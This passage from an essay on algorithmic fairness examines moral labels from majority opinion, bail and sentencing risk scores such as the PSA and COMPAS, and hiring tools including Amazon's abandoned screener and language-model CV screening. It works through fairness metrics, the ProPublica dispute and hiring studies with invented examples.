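Defenders of trained models can fairly reply that their critics also rely on human judgements. Critics draw on judgements about equality when they condemn a model for repeating hostility towards Roma, as do the Delphi researchers when they condemn their own model for denying rights to poor people. Knight holds that there is little else to start from. The critics can accept this and still object to letting the number of people who hold a view decide the matter, because a view about equality and a prejudice against Roma may be equally common, and only reasons can show which should give way.

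### Moral change after the training date

A model trained in Switzerland in 1959 on majority labels would have learned that women should not vote. Strong post-training could have weakened its ability to set out the case for women's suffrage. Its advice might also have slowed the change in opinion, since Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' advice influenced users' judgements. Later models would have learned partly from text that the first model's users wrote.

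A developer can repeat the survey every year and retrain the model when opinion changes, but until then the model will reproduce any moral error that most people share.

A model could still help people change their minds. It could show a user that her verdicts differ when only the sex of the person in the story changes, or make the best case for a view she has never heard anyone defend. To make this possible, developers would have to keep minority judgements in the data, with dates and reasons, and check that training hasn't removed the model's ability to express them. An Overton model would not be enough for the earliest reformers, because a view with hardly any support falls outside the range of views it presents unless someone recognises the evidence for it.

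The Swiss reformers were in a better position because a third of voters already held their view in 1959, twelve years before it won. A label that recorded only the majority's view would have left out that third.

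## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Unlike a majority label, which despite its faults records what some people thought was right, the records behind a court's risk score aren't moral judgements. The clerks and officers who kept them weren't giving an opinion on who belongs in jail.

Developers and courts make moral choices when they produce a risk score and when they act on it, though most of these choices look like technical details.

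### Nine facts about a defendant

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool developed by the American foundation now called Arnold Ventures, is easy to follow because its scoring table is public. Nobody has to interview the defendant, because the tool uses only nine facts from official records: the defendant's age; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was pending at the time; any earlier convictions for misdemeanours, felonies and violence; missed court dates in the last two years; older missed court dates; and any earlier sentence to jail or prison.

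Frank, an invented defendant, is 21 and has no convictions. Police arrest him for shoplifting while he is awaiting trial on another charge, and he missed one court date last year.

| Fact about Frank | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One missed court date in the last two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total points | 3 | 6 |
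| Score on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 | 4 |

The points reflect how strongly each fact was associated with missed court dates and new arrests among earlier defendants. Choosing which facts to count also required judgements about fairness. Including a defendant's job and housing might improve the predictions, but a court that counted them would jail some people partly for being poor. Frank's age counts against him, although he can't help it and sentencing judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. His pending charge adds three points to his score, even if a jury later acquits him.

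Local officials draw up the chart that converts Frank's two scores of 4 into a recommendation, such as release with monthly check-ins, so the same scores can lead to a different recommendation in another county.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that its questionnaire has 137 items, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. The software gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for rearrest, violence and missing court, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that courts and other agencies had assessed more than a million people with COMPAS by 2018. Its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), treats the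 software as proprietary.

### What an arrest measures

A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the developer of a risk score only has records of arrests. Police arrest some innocent people and never find many of those who commit crimes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. So some people with no new offence on record probably committed one.

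Police miss some people's offences more often than others', which can distort risk scores based on arrests. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods will buy illegal drugs this year. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and catch two in three of the buyers there, but only one in three in the other. The arrest rates are 20% and 10%. A model trained on these records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky for the same behaviour, and it will look accurate because the developer also tests it on arrest records. Leaving out addresses doesn't solve the problem, because heavy policing also gives people longer criminal records.

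The PSA's promoters used to call one of its scores "new criminal activity" and now call it "new criminal arrest", which is a more accurate name. A developer can also pick a narrower target variable, such as arrest for violence, which probably depends less on where police patrol. But violent arrests are rarer and so harder to predict. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Only 20% of the people COMPAS had flagged as at risk of violence had a new arrest for a violent crime within two years.

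A missed court date is an equally crude measure. A defendant who leaves the state gets the same label as one whose bus was late, although a text message the day before might have been enough to get the second defendant to court.

### How likely is likely enough

Suppose that Frank's chance of doing harm if released is *p*. Let *C_r* be the cost of a harmful release and *C_d* the cost of a needless detention, meaning the detention of someone who would have done no harm. Then:

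expected cost of releasing him = *p* × *C_r*

expected cost of detaining him = (1 − *p*) × *C_d*

Detention costs less when *p* × *C_r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C_d*. Rearranging gives the rule:

detain when *p* > *C_d* ÷ (*C_d* + *C_r*)

| Judgement about the costs | Detain when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| A needless detention is ten times worse | 91% |
| Both are equally bad | 50% |
| A harmful release is 2.6 times worse | 28% |
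| A harmful release is 15 times worse | 6% |

Chouldechova cites the ratios of 2.6 and 15 as estimates from American criminal justice. The ten-to-one ratio at the top resembles William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who holds that view about bail would detain almost nobody based on a COMPAS score. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women with high scores were arrested again within two years, mostly not for violence. Someone who accepts the 15-to-one ratio would use the same scores to detain nearly everyone.

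The formula also implicitly assumes that detaining a person who would have done harm does no harm itself. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* points out that people can lose their jobs, homes or medical treatment when they are jailed, and this is true whether or not they would have committed a crime. If the harm of detention, *C_d*, counts in every case, the court should detain only when *p* × *C_r* is greater than *C_d*, so the threshold becomes *C_d* ÷ *C_r*. Whether a dangerous defendant's lost home counts is a moral judgement, and when *C_d* and *C_r* are equal, counting it raises the threshold from 50% to 100%, which means the court should never detain anyone.

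### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even the probability *p* is less reliable than it appears. Courts can observe how a defendant behaves on release only if they release him, a problem known as selective labels.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records. A judge releases the 60 whose relatives came to court to support them, and police rearrest nine of the 60, or 15%. The judge jails the other 40. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 15% risk for everyone with that record. But if 16 of the jailed 40 would also have been rearrested, the true risk is 25%. The developer has no data on whose relatives came to court and can't find out what the jailed 40 would have done.

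*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in a study of several hundred thousand bail cases in New York City. State law required judges there to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main target variable was a missed court date, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

Their most convincing comparison relies on some judges being stricter than others, while cases are assigned to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge, with the same mix of cases, releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to select ten of them to jail. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. Because the outcomes of all 90 are on record, the researchers don't have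 to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. They found that defendants missed court less often under the model's selections than under the strict judges' decisions.

The headline results require more guesswork because a citywide rule would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. In one simulation, the model's rule reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Arrests for violence also fell, and the researchers found that a court could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. They think the gains would be large even after allowing for what the records leave out. They may be right, but these are upper figures from a simulation in which every judge follows the model's rule.

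Much of the gain comes from a few very risky defendants. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

The researchers also trained a model on the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, which makes it the closest equivalent to Delphi in the courts. It predicted from a defendant's file whether a judge would jail him, and following its predictions would have produced better outcomes than the judges' actual decisions did. The model had learned what judges usually do in such cases, so its predictions did not reflect whatever led a particular judge to depart from the pattern, such as his mood or the defendant's manner in court. Those departures apparently did more harm than good. But such a model also reproduces any mistake that most judges make. The model trained on defendants'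 behaviour did better still.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan found signs of similar mistakes in 758,027 pretrial decisions from New York City. According to Courthouse News, at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. A judge fails this test if he jails safer defendants and releases riskier ones in a way that no weighing of the harms of detention and release would explain. Strict and lenient judges can both pass, since they may weigh those harms differently.

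Both studies have to make assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. A judge who releases a woman because nobody else can look after her children may know that she is as risky as the model predicts but think the children matter more. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked violent crime and race because judges may care about more than the predicted outcome, but nobody can check for every good reason a judge might have.

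### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later arrest records. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest within two years, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
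| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Black defendants who had no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than rearrested Black defendants to have a low score.

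Northpointe rejected this conclusion, as equivant's *Response to ProPublica* recounts. It argued that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both races, because about six in ten people of each race who got one had a new arrest. A judge needs this consistency because she knows a defendant's score but not whether he will be arrested again. If the same score meant a 63% chance of a new arrest for one race and 40% for the other, she would have to take race into account to read it correctly. ProPublica replied that things look very different to the defendants whom the tool wrongly classified as future criminals.

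Differences in age and criminal record explain part of the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The gap also persisted when she counted only high scores as predictions of rearrest.

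ProPublica's data also wrongly included some rearrested defendants for whom two years hadn't passed since their assessment. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, and the overall rate of rearrest drops from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. It lowers the figures of 63% and 59% by more, which means a medium or high score was a weaker warning than either side had supposed.

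### Lay people against the software

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS was more accurate than people with no expertise. They gave each of 400 online workers 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, listing sex, age, current charge and number of previous adult and juvenile offences. The workers predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years and learned after each answer whether they were right. Their average accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

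Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess people's needs and play no part in the risk score. This corrects a misunderstanding, but it makes the result easier to believe, because a tool that uses only a few facts has less room to outperform a formula that uses two.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an earlier experiment and got almost the same result. They then made it more like a courtroom by not telling participants whether their predictions were right, since judges seldom find out. When the task was to predict violent arrests, which happened to only 11% of defendants, people without feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89% of the time. The participants knew the 11% figure but still predicted violence far too often.

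A program that predicts no violence from anyone also scores 89%, so that figure is weak evidence of predictive skill. A better test is whether people and tools can rank defendants by risk. In one set of cases, Lin and colleagues described each person to participants in detail, including employment and drug use, and looked at who later went back to prison. The half that participants rated riskier contained 58% of those who went back, barely more than the 50% expected in a randomly chosen half. The half rated riskier by LSI-R, another widely used tool, contained 74%.

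Scientific American reports that researchers who worked on the earlier study disputed these results. Neither experiment used judges as participants, so neither shows how a score compares with a judge's own prediction. Together, the experiments suggest that tools have an advantage when there is a lot of information and little feedback, but that a judge with a short published table could do most of what COMPAS does.

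### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's can't both be met when one group has a higher rate of rearrest, unless the predictions are perfect. Her argument uses four quantities, calculated separately for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group whom police rearrest.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest.
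- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool didn't flag.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool did flag.

They always satisfy this equation:

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

To see why, suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 people, a base rate of 0.5. With an *FNR* of 0.35, the tool flags 65% of those 500, or 325 people. With a *PPV* of 0.6, those 325 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who are not rearrested, or 43%.

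In another group of 1,000 people, the base rate is 0.3 and everything else is the same. The tool flags 195 of the 300 people police rearrest and 130 of the 700 they don't, so its false positive rate is 130 ÷ 700, or 19%. The tool is equally reliable for both groups and misses the same share of future arrests, yet its false positive rate is more than twice as high in one group as in the other.

In the Broward data, the base rates of rearrest were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A developer could equalize the false positive rates while keeping the positive predictive values equal, but Chouldechova calculates that the tool would then have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants whom police later rearrest.

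The conflict doesn't come from sorting people into high and low. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if, for example, police rearrest 30% of the people in each group who have a score of 30%. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate. Let *y* be the average score of people with a new arrest and *x* the average score of people without one:

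*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

Suppose we also want *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so that, for example, harmless people get the same average score in either group. With a base rate of 0.5, the equation gives *x* + *y* = 1. With a base rate of 0.3, it gives 0.3*y* + 0.7*x* = 0.3. The only solution to both is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which requires perfect prediction.

There is a way around part of this. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when calibrated scores can give equal error rates at a single threshold. They can do so only by giving up equal *PPV*. Here is a small invented case with just two scores per group and a threshold of 50%:

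| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 72% | 53% |
| Low score | 32% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% |

Every score here matches the actual rearrest rate among the people who receive it. But if the court raises its threshold to 60%, nobody in the second group is above it and the groups' error rates are no longer equal. People who are not rearrested also still have a higher average score in the first group (42%) than in the second (26%), as the proof implies. Reich and Vijaykumar's method removed the gap in error rates from COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. Such a method may have to give the same score to people whom a more accurate tool could distinguish, so some defendants could be jailed in order to equalize error rates between groups.

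### Which measure should hold

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend estimating everyone's risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold to everybody. Two defendants with the same risk get the same decision, whatever their race. False positive rates will usually differ between racial groups because the groups contain different mixes of people, but on this view a defendant's treatment shouldn't depend on who else is in his group.

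The Broward figures show how misleading false positive rates can be. Suppose police arrested another 1,600 harmless Black residents on trivial charges, and COMPAS gave them all low scores. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 24% (805 ÷ 3,395), about the same as the rate for white defendants. But the 805 defendants who were false positives would be no better off, and 1,600 more people would have needless arrests on their records.

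*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by treating fairness as a question about thresholds. If a score of 50% means a real risk of 50% for one group and 40% for another, a court that detains everyone above 50% in effect holds the second group to a harsher standard. Calibration is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because the court may have chosen a bad threshold or be using a needlessly inaccurate tool.

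Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that calibration guarantees little. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes how a bank could use calibrated scores to discriminate against Black applicants. Suppose the bank scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income. If Black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood gets the same bad score as her neighbours, and the bank can turn away nearly all Black applicants while citing its statistics as justification. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole districts.

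Treating equal scores alike can also mean holding different groups to different thresholds of risk. In Broward, women with high COMPAS scores were rearrested less often than men with high scores, so a judge who treated those scores as equal was holding women to a lower threshold of risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. The obvious remedy is to include sex in the calculation, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Most people who find this reasonable for sex would strongly object to it for race, although the statistical argument is the same.

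ProPublica's complaint still has force when a high score leads to punishment. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives low-risk offenders the shortest sentence the guidelines allow and high-risk offenders the longest. Among people who will have no new arrest, the average difference between the groups is:

extra sentence = (longest − shortest) × difference in false positive rates

If the guidelines allow three to twelve months, the Broward rates would mean about two extra months on average for Black offenders who would not have been rearrested. Nobody can identify these people in advance, but they serve the extra time for the sake of other people's safety. The same difference is much less troubling when a high score leads to help rather than a longer sentence, as it is meant to in federal probation.

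A court could equalise false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each race. It would then jail white defendants at a risk level at which it released Black defendants, which is hard to justify to the white defendants. If a court has to choose between the measures, a single threshold is the better rule, provided the score measures danger. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the score measured policing, so a single threshold on the chance of arrest would treat equally dangerous people differently, and the calibration test would not reveal it.

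### The case against using scores

Some critics oppose risk scores no matter how well calibrated they are. They object to jailing people who haven't been convicted on the basis of what others with similar records went on to do. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organisation that had promoted bail tools for years, withdrew its support in 2020, saying that the tools rely on data from an unequal justice system.

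Defenders of risk scores usually reply that judges predict in any case, and that a court without a score still jails people on a guess. Chouldechova makes a version of this reply, citing a large literature in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and she argues against abandoning them over bad headlines. Kleinberg and colleagues' results also suggest that a good tool could keep many people out of jail. These arguments are persuasive where the law already allows courts to detain people for being dangerous, but they don't show that the law should allow it. Someone who thinks the state may jail only the guilty can consistently reject both the judge's guess and the score.

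The objection is stronger in sentencing, where a court has to decide what an offender deserves as well as what he might do next. Two people who commit the same burglary together are equally to blame for it, but the younger one will usually have the higher score. Giving him a longer sentence because of that score would punish him for his age. Rawls thought people would stop blaming someone for traits he couldn't have changed by choice once they considered the principle involved. A court that uses a tool that counts youth against an offender risks doing something very similar. It can avoid this by letting scores influence only where or how someone serves a sentence, not how long it is.

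### Tools in use and out of use

New Jersey courts have used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide since January 2017, when the state eliminated almost all money bail. In November 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with release decisions based on risk assessment. In federal prisons, a tool called PATTERN helps determine which prisoners can earn earlier release under the First Step Act of 2018.

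In England and Wales, scores matter more after conviction. Probation officers use the Offender Assessment System, or OASys, to prepare reports for sentencing courts and to supervise people afterwards. One of its components, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, uses age, sex and criminal record to predict proven reoffending, meaning a new conviction or caution. This measure excludes arrests that lead to neither, but it still depends on whom the police catch. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice was developing a replacement for OASys, and that July it announced a separate tool to predict violence inside prisons.

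Durham's police force used a tool called HART to help decide which suspects could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Its designers made it more likely to overestimate a suspect's risk than underestimate it, because they thought missing a dangerous person was the worse mistake. The force stopped using HART in 2020, citing the work it took to keep the model up to date.

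## Hiring tools and the definition of a good candidate

A bail tool predicts something a clerk can look up, such as a missed court date. Employers keep no record of who was a good candidate, so the developer of a hiring tool has to pick something employers do record and treat it as a measure of merit.

### Four meanings of merit

Grace, an invented applicant, has a degree in theatre, taught herself statistics and wants a job as a data analyst. A model could score her on any of these outcomes:

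| What the model predicts | What counts as merit | Who has a label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a recruiter would pick her CV | Appealing to past recruiters | Every applicant |
| Whether the firm would hire her after an interview | Impressing the interviewers | People who got an interview |
| Her performance rating | Impressing her manager | People the firm hired |
| How long she would stay | Not leaving | People the firm hired |

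Recruiters' past choices are the most convenient training target because every applicant has a label. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe this as a common approach, along with a variant that predicts hiring but counts applicants who were never interviewed as failures. They reject both because a recruiter's decision doesn't show whether it was a good one. One study they cite found that recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. In another, a recruiter at an elite firm warmed to an applicant because she played squash.

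Interviewers have more information about applicants. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, interviewers set applicants business problems but also graded them on "cultural fit". The managers who write performance ratings have seen the employee work, but they have biases too. Li and colleagues cite research in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential than men.

Judging candidates by how long they are likely to stay can penalize them for how a firm treated earlier employees, even though length of stay seems the safest measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a manager bullies the women in his department and most of them leave within a year. A model trained on the firm's records would rate women as poor hires, and its predictions about who leaves early would be accurate. The measure also doesn't distinguish someone who left for a better job from someone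 the firm dismissed for theft.

Every target except the first also has the problem of selective labels, as bail records do.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

The usual example of a model that learned the wrong pattern from past data is one that Amazon built and abandoned. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

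According to these people, a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 on software that would give job candidates one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the software wasn't treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club. One person said it also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

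Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't use others. Leaving addresses out of a risk score has the same problem. The software also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results that seemed almost random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. So bias against women, the reason people remember, was only one of the reasons for the failure.

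Amazon declined to discuss the technical problems. It said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute the anonymous sources' claim that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. No outsider has been able to measure how large the penalty for "women's" was or whether it kept anyone from being hired.

Dastin reports only that the models learned from patterns in CVs people had sent in, and doesn't specify the target variable. The tool may have learned from Amazon's hiring decisions, as people often say. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman argues that software which looks for CVs resembling those in its training data is practically certain to reproduce the existing workforce. On this account, a shortage of women among the CVs would have been enough to bias the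 models, even without any record of a recruiter rejecting a woman.

### A model that takes chances

When a model has data only on the kinds of people an employer has already tried, one remedy is to have it select other kinds too. Li and colleagues tested this using records of 88,666 applications, from January 2016 to April 2019, to a Fortune 500 company that hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about 90% of interviews led to no hire.

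The researchers trained their models on applicants from 2016 and 2017 who had been interviewed, to predict whether the firm would hire someone it interviewed. Each model then chose among the applicants from 2018 and early 2019, and could choose only as many people as the recruiters had chosen.

One model used ordinary supervised learning and picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The researchers added the results for people it picked to its training data, but it never picked anyone in order to learn more. It had little evidence about some groups, because the firm hired roughly 500 people over the whole period, fewer than 30 of them Black or Hispanic.

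The other model gave applicants an exploration bonus, which is larger when the model is less sure about them:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose Harry's CV resembles hundreds that the firm has followed up. His predicted chance is 12% and the uncertainty is one percentage point, so he scores about 14. Grace's predicted chance is 9%, but the firm has interviewed hardly any theatre graduates and the uncertainty is four points, so she scores about 17. The supervised model would select Harry for an interview, and the exploring model would select Grace. If the firm interviews several people like Grace and hires none, both her predicted chance and the uncertainty fall, and the exploring model stops selecting theatre graduates. If they do well, the firm has found a source of good analysts that the supervised model would have missed.

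In the actual formula, the uncertainty grows as an applicant's features move away from the average, especially features that vary little in the training data. Nothing in it rewards diversity as such, and it can favour an unusual degree as readily as an unusual ethnicity. But the two models chose very different people:

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Supervised model | Exploring model |
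|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired after interview | | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The last row gives estimates because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues used the results of interviewed applicants with similar CVs to estimate how those people would have done. That works only if recruiters weren't screening out weak candidates for reasons missing from the data. This assumption is fairly believable here, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the researchers. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those let through by strict recruiters did no better at interview than those let through by lenient ones.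 If recruiters were good at spotting weak candidates, the strict ones' picks should have been stronger.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate the recruiters. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who didn't, it ranked the first higher 77% of the time, so it had learned the recruiters' habits quite well. Yet the interviewees it scored highly were no more likely to be hired than the others. When it and the exploring model each selected the half of the interviewees they scored highest, the firm had hired 6.3% of those selected only by the imitator and 16.6% of those selected only by the exploring model. Imitation apparently worked less well for these recruiters than in New York's bail records, where a model that copied judges did better than the judges themselves.

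Li and colleagues conclude that an employer need not give up quality to gain diversity. Their evidence supports this conclusion for the firm they studied, with some reservations. The exploring model never ran live, so if it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. Its bonuses also shrink as it learns, so the extra interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants would continue only if enough of those applicants did well.

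A bigger reservation is that the study defines "quality" as the firm making an offer and the applicant accepting it. The researchers acknowledge that managers' biases may affect offers and that the study has no objective measure to use instead. For the few employees with performance ratings and promotions on record, both models' scores seemed to track success at work better than the imitator's did, but the researchers call this evidence noisy. Exploration gives Grace a better chance of meeting the interviewers' standard, but it can't show whether an analyst needs to fit the firm's culture.

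### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long used a simpler check on who gets through. The four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb, is based on the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, counts as a sign of adverse impact. The tool would have had to advance at least 48 women to reach four-fifths.

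The ratio is unreliable when numbers are small. If the tool advances 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.67, and advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.83. With the larger numbers, a gap of nine percentage points or more would arise by chance only about 4% of the time if men and women were equally likely to advance.

Passing the rule doesn't show that a tool measures merit, because the ratio only compares how often each group advances. Suppose half the applicants of each sex could do the job well, and the tool advances 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women because it predicts that they will stay a long time. The ratio is 1.00. But if only 30 of the 60 in each group can do the job well, the employer could have done equally well by choosing applicants at random.

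A hiring test that has an adverse impact on one group may still be a good test. A fire service that tests whether applicants can carry an unconscious adult down a ladder will probably advance fewer women than men, but the job may require that ability. Under the main US federal statute on race and sex discrimination in employment, an employer can defend such a test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Nobody has to examine what the test measures before that stage.

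In Li and colleagues' study, the recruiters' choices gave Black and Hispanic applicants, counted as one group, a ratio of about 0.60 compared with white applicants. The supervised model would have lowered it to 0.22. The exploring model would have made Black and Hispanic applicants the most selected group, with ratios of 0.63 for white applicants and 0.40 for Asian applicants. It would therefore have failed the rule by a wider margin than the recruiters, even though it did the most for the groups the firm had overlooked. A version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, and it chose more Asian and fewer white applicants than the full version.

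### Language models reading CVs

An employer can also give the CVs to a language model instead of training its own. Nobody then chooses a target variable, and the model's criteria for a good candidate come from its training text, its raters and the employer's prompt. Researchers usually test such screeners by changing only the name on a CV, so that any difference in the result must come from the name.

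Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A recruiter can use such a model to rank CVs by how close they are to the job description. Their tests used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests, and women's names in only 11.1%.

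More recent studies of chatbots find a preference for women instead. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men got lower ones. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, and they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models that showed little bias in a simple test became biased when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. They favoured women over men and Black applicants over white ones, with gaps of up to 12 percentage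 points in interview rates.

The experiments disagree partly because they tested different kinds of software. An embedding model measures how similar two texts are, so a man's name can bring a CV closer to a job description that reads like text usually found near men's names. In post-training, chatbot developers often try to remove prejudice against women and minorities, and they may have overcorrected. That explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't test it directly.

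The numbers also measure different things. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant advantage, and a small advantage can be significant if there are enough comparisons. An and colleagues estimate that the differences they found would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1–3 percentage points. If 30% of one group and 28% of another advance, the adverse impact ratio is 0.93, which passes easily. Rozado's results give a ratio of 0.76 for men (43.1 ÷ 56.9), which fails. But his models had to choose one of two people, and a model that rates two CVs at 7.01 and 7.00 out of ten can pick the same one every time. The bias therefore depends both on which model an employer buys and on whether the employer uses it to score candidates or to choose between them.

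These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Other parts of a CV besides the name might also sway a model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, compared CV text written by people with versions written by language models. The models tended to prefer their own versions, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

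Using the employer's preferred chatbot doesn't make someone a better candidate. The four-fifths rule wouldn't detect the advantage this gives unless one group used that chatbot more than another. Xu and colleagues found that simple measures could cut the bias by more than half, so it may be easier to fix than a preference built into years of hiring records.

### Interviews led by AI

The strongest evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). A recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed every interview and made every hiring decision.

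AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after a month by 17%. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. Applicants the AI interviewed also reported gender discrimination about half as often. Analysis of the transcripts suggests that the AI drew out more of the information recruiters need.

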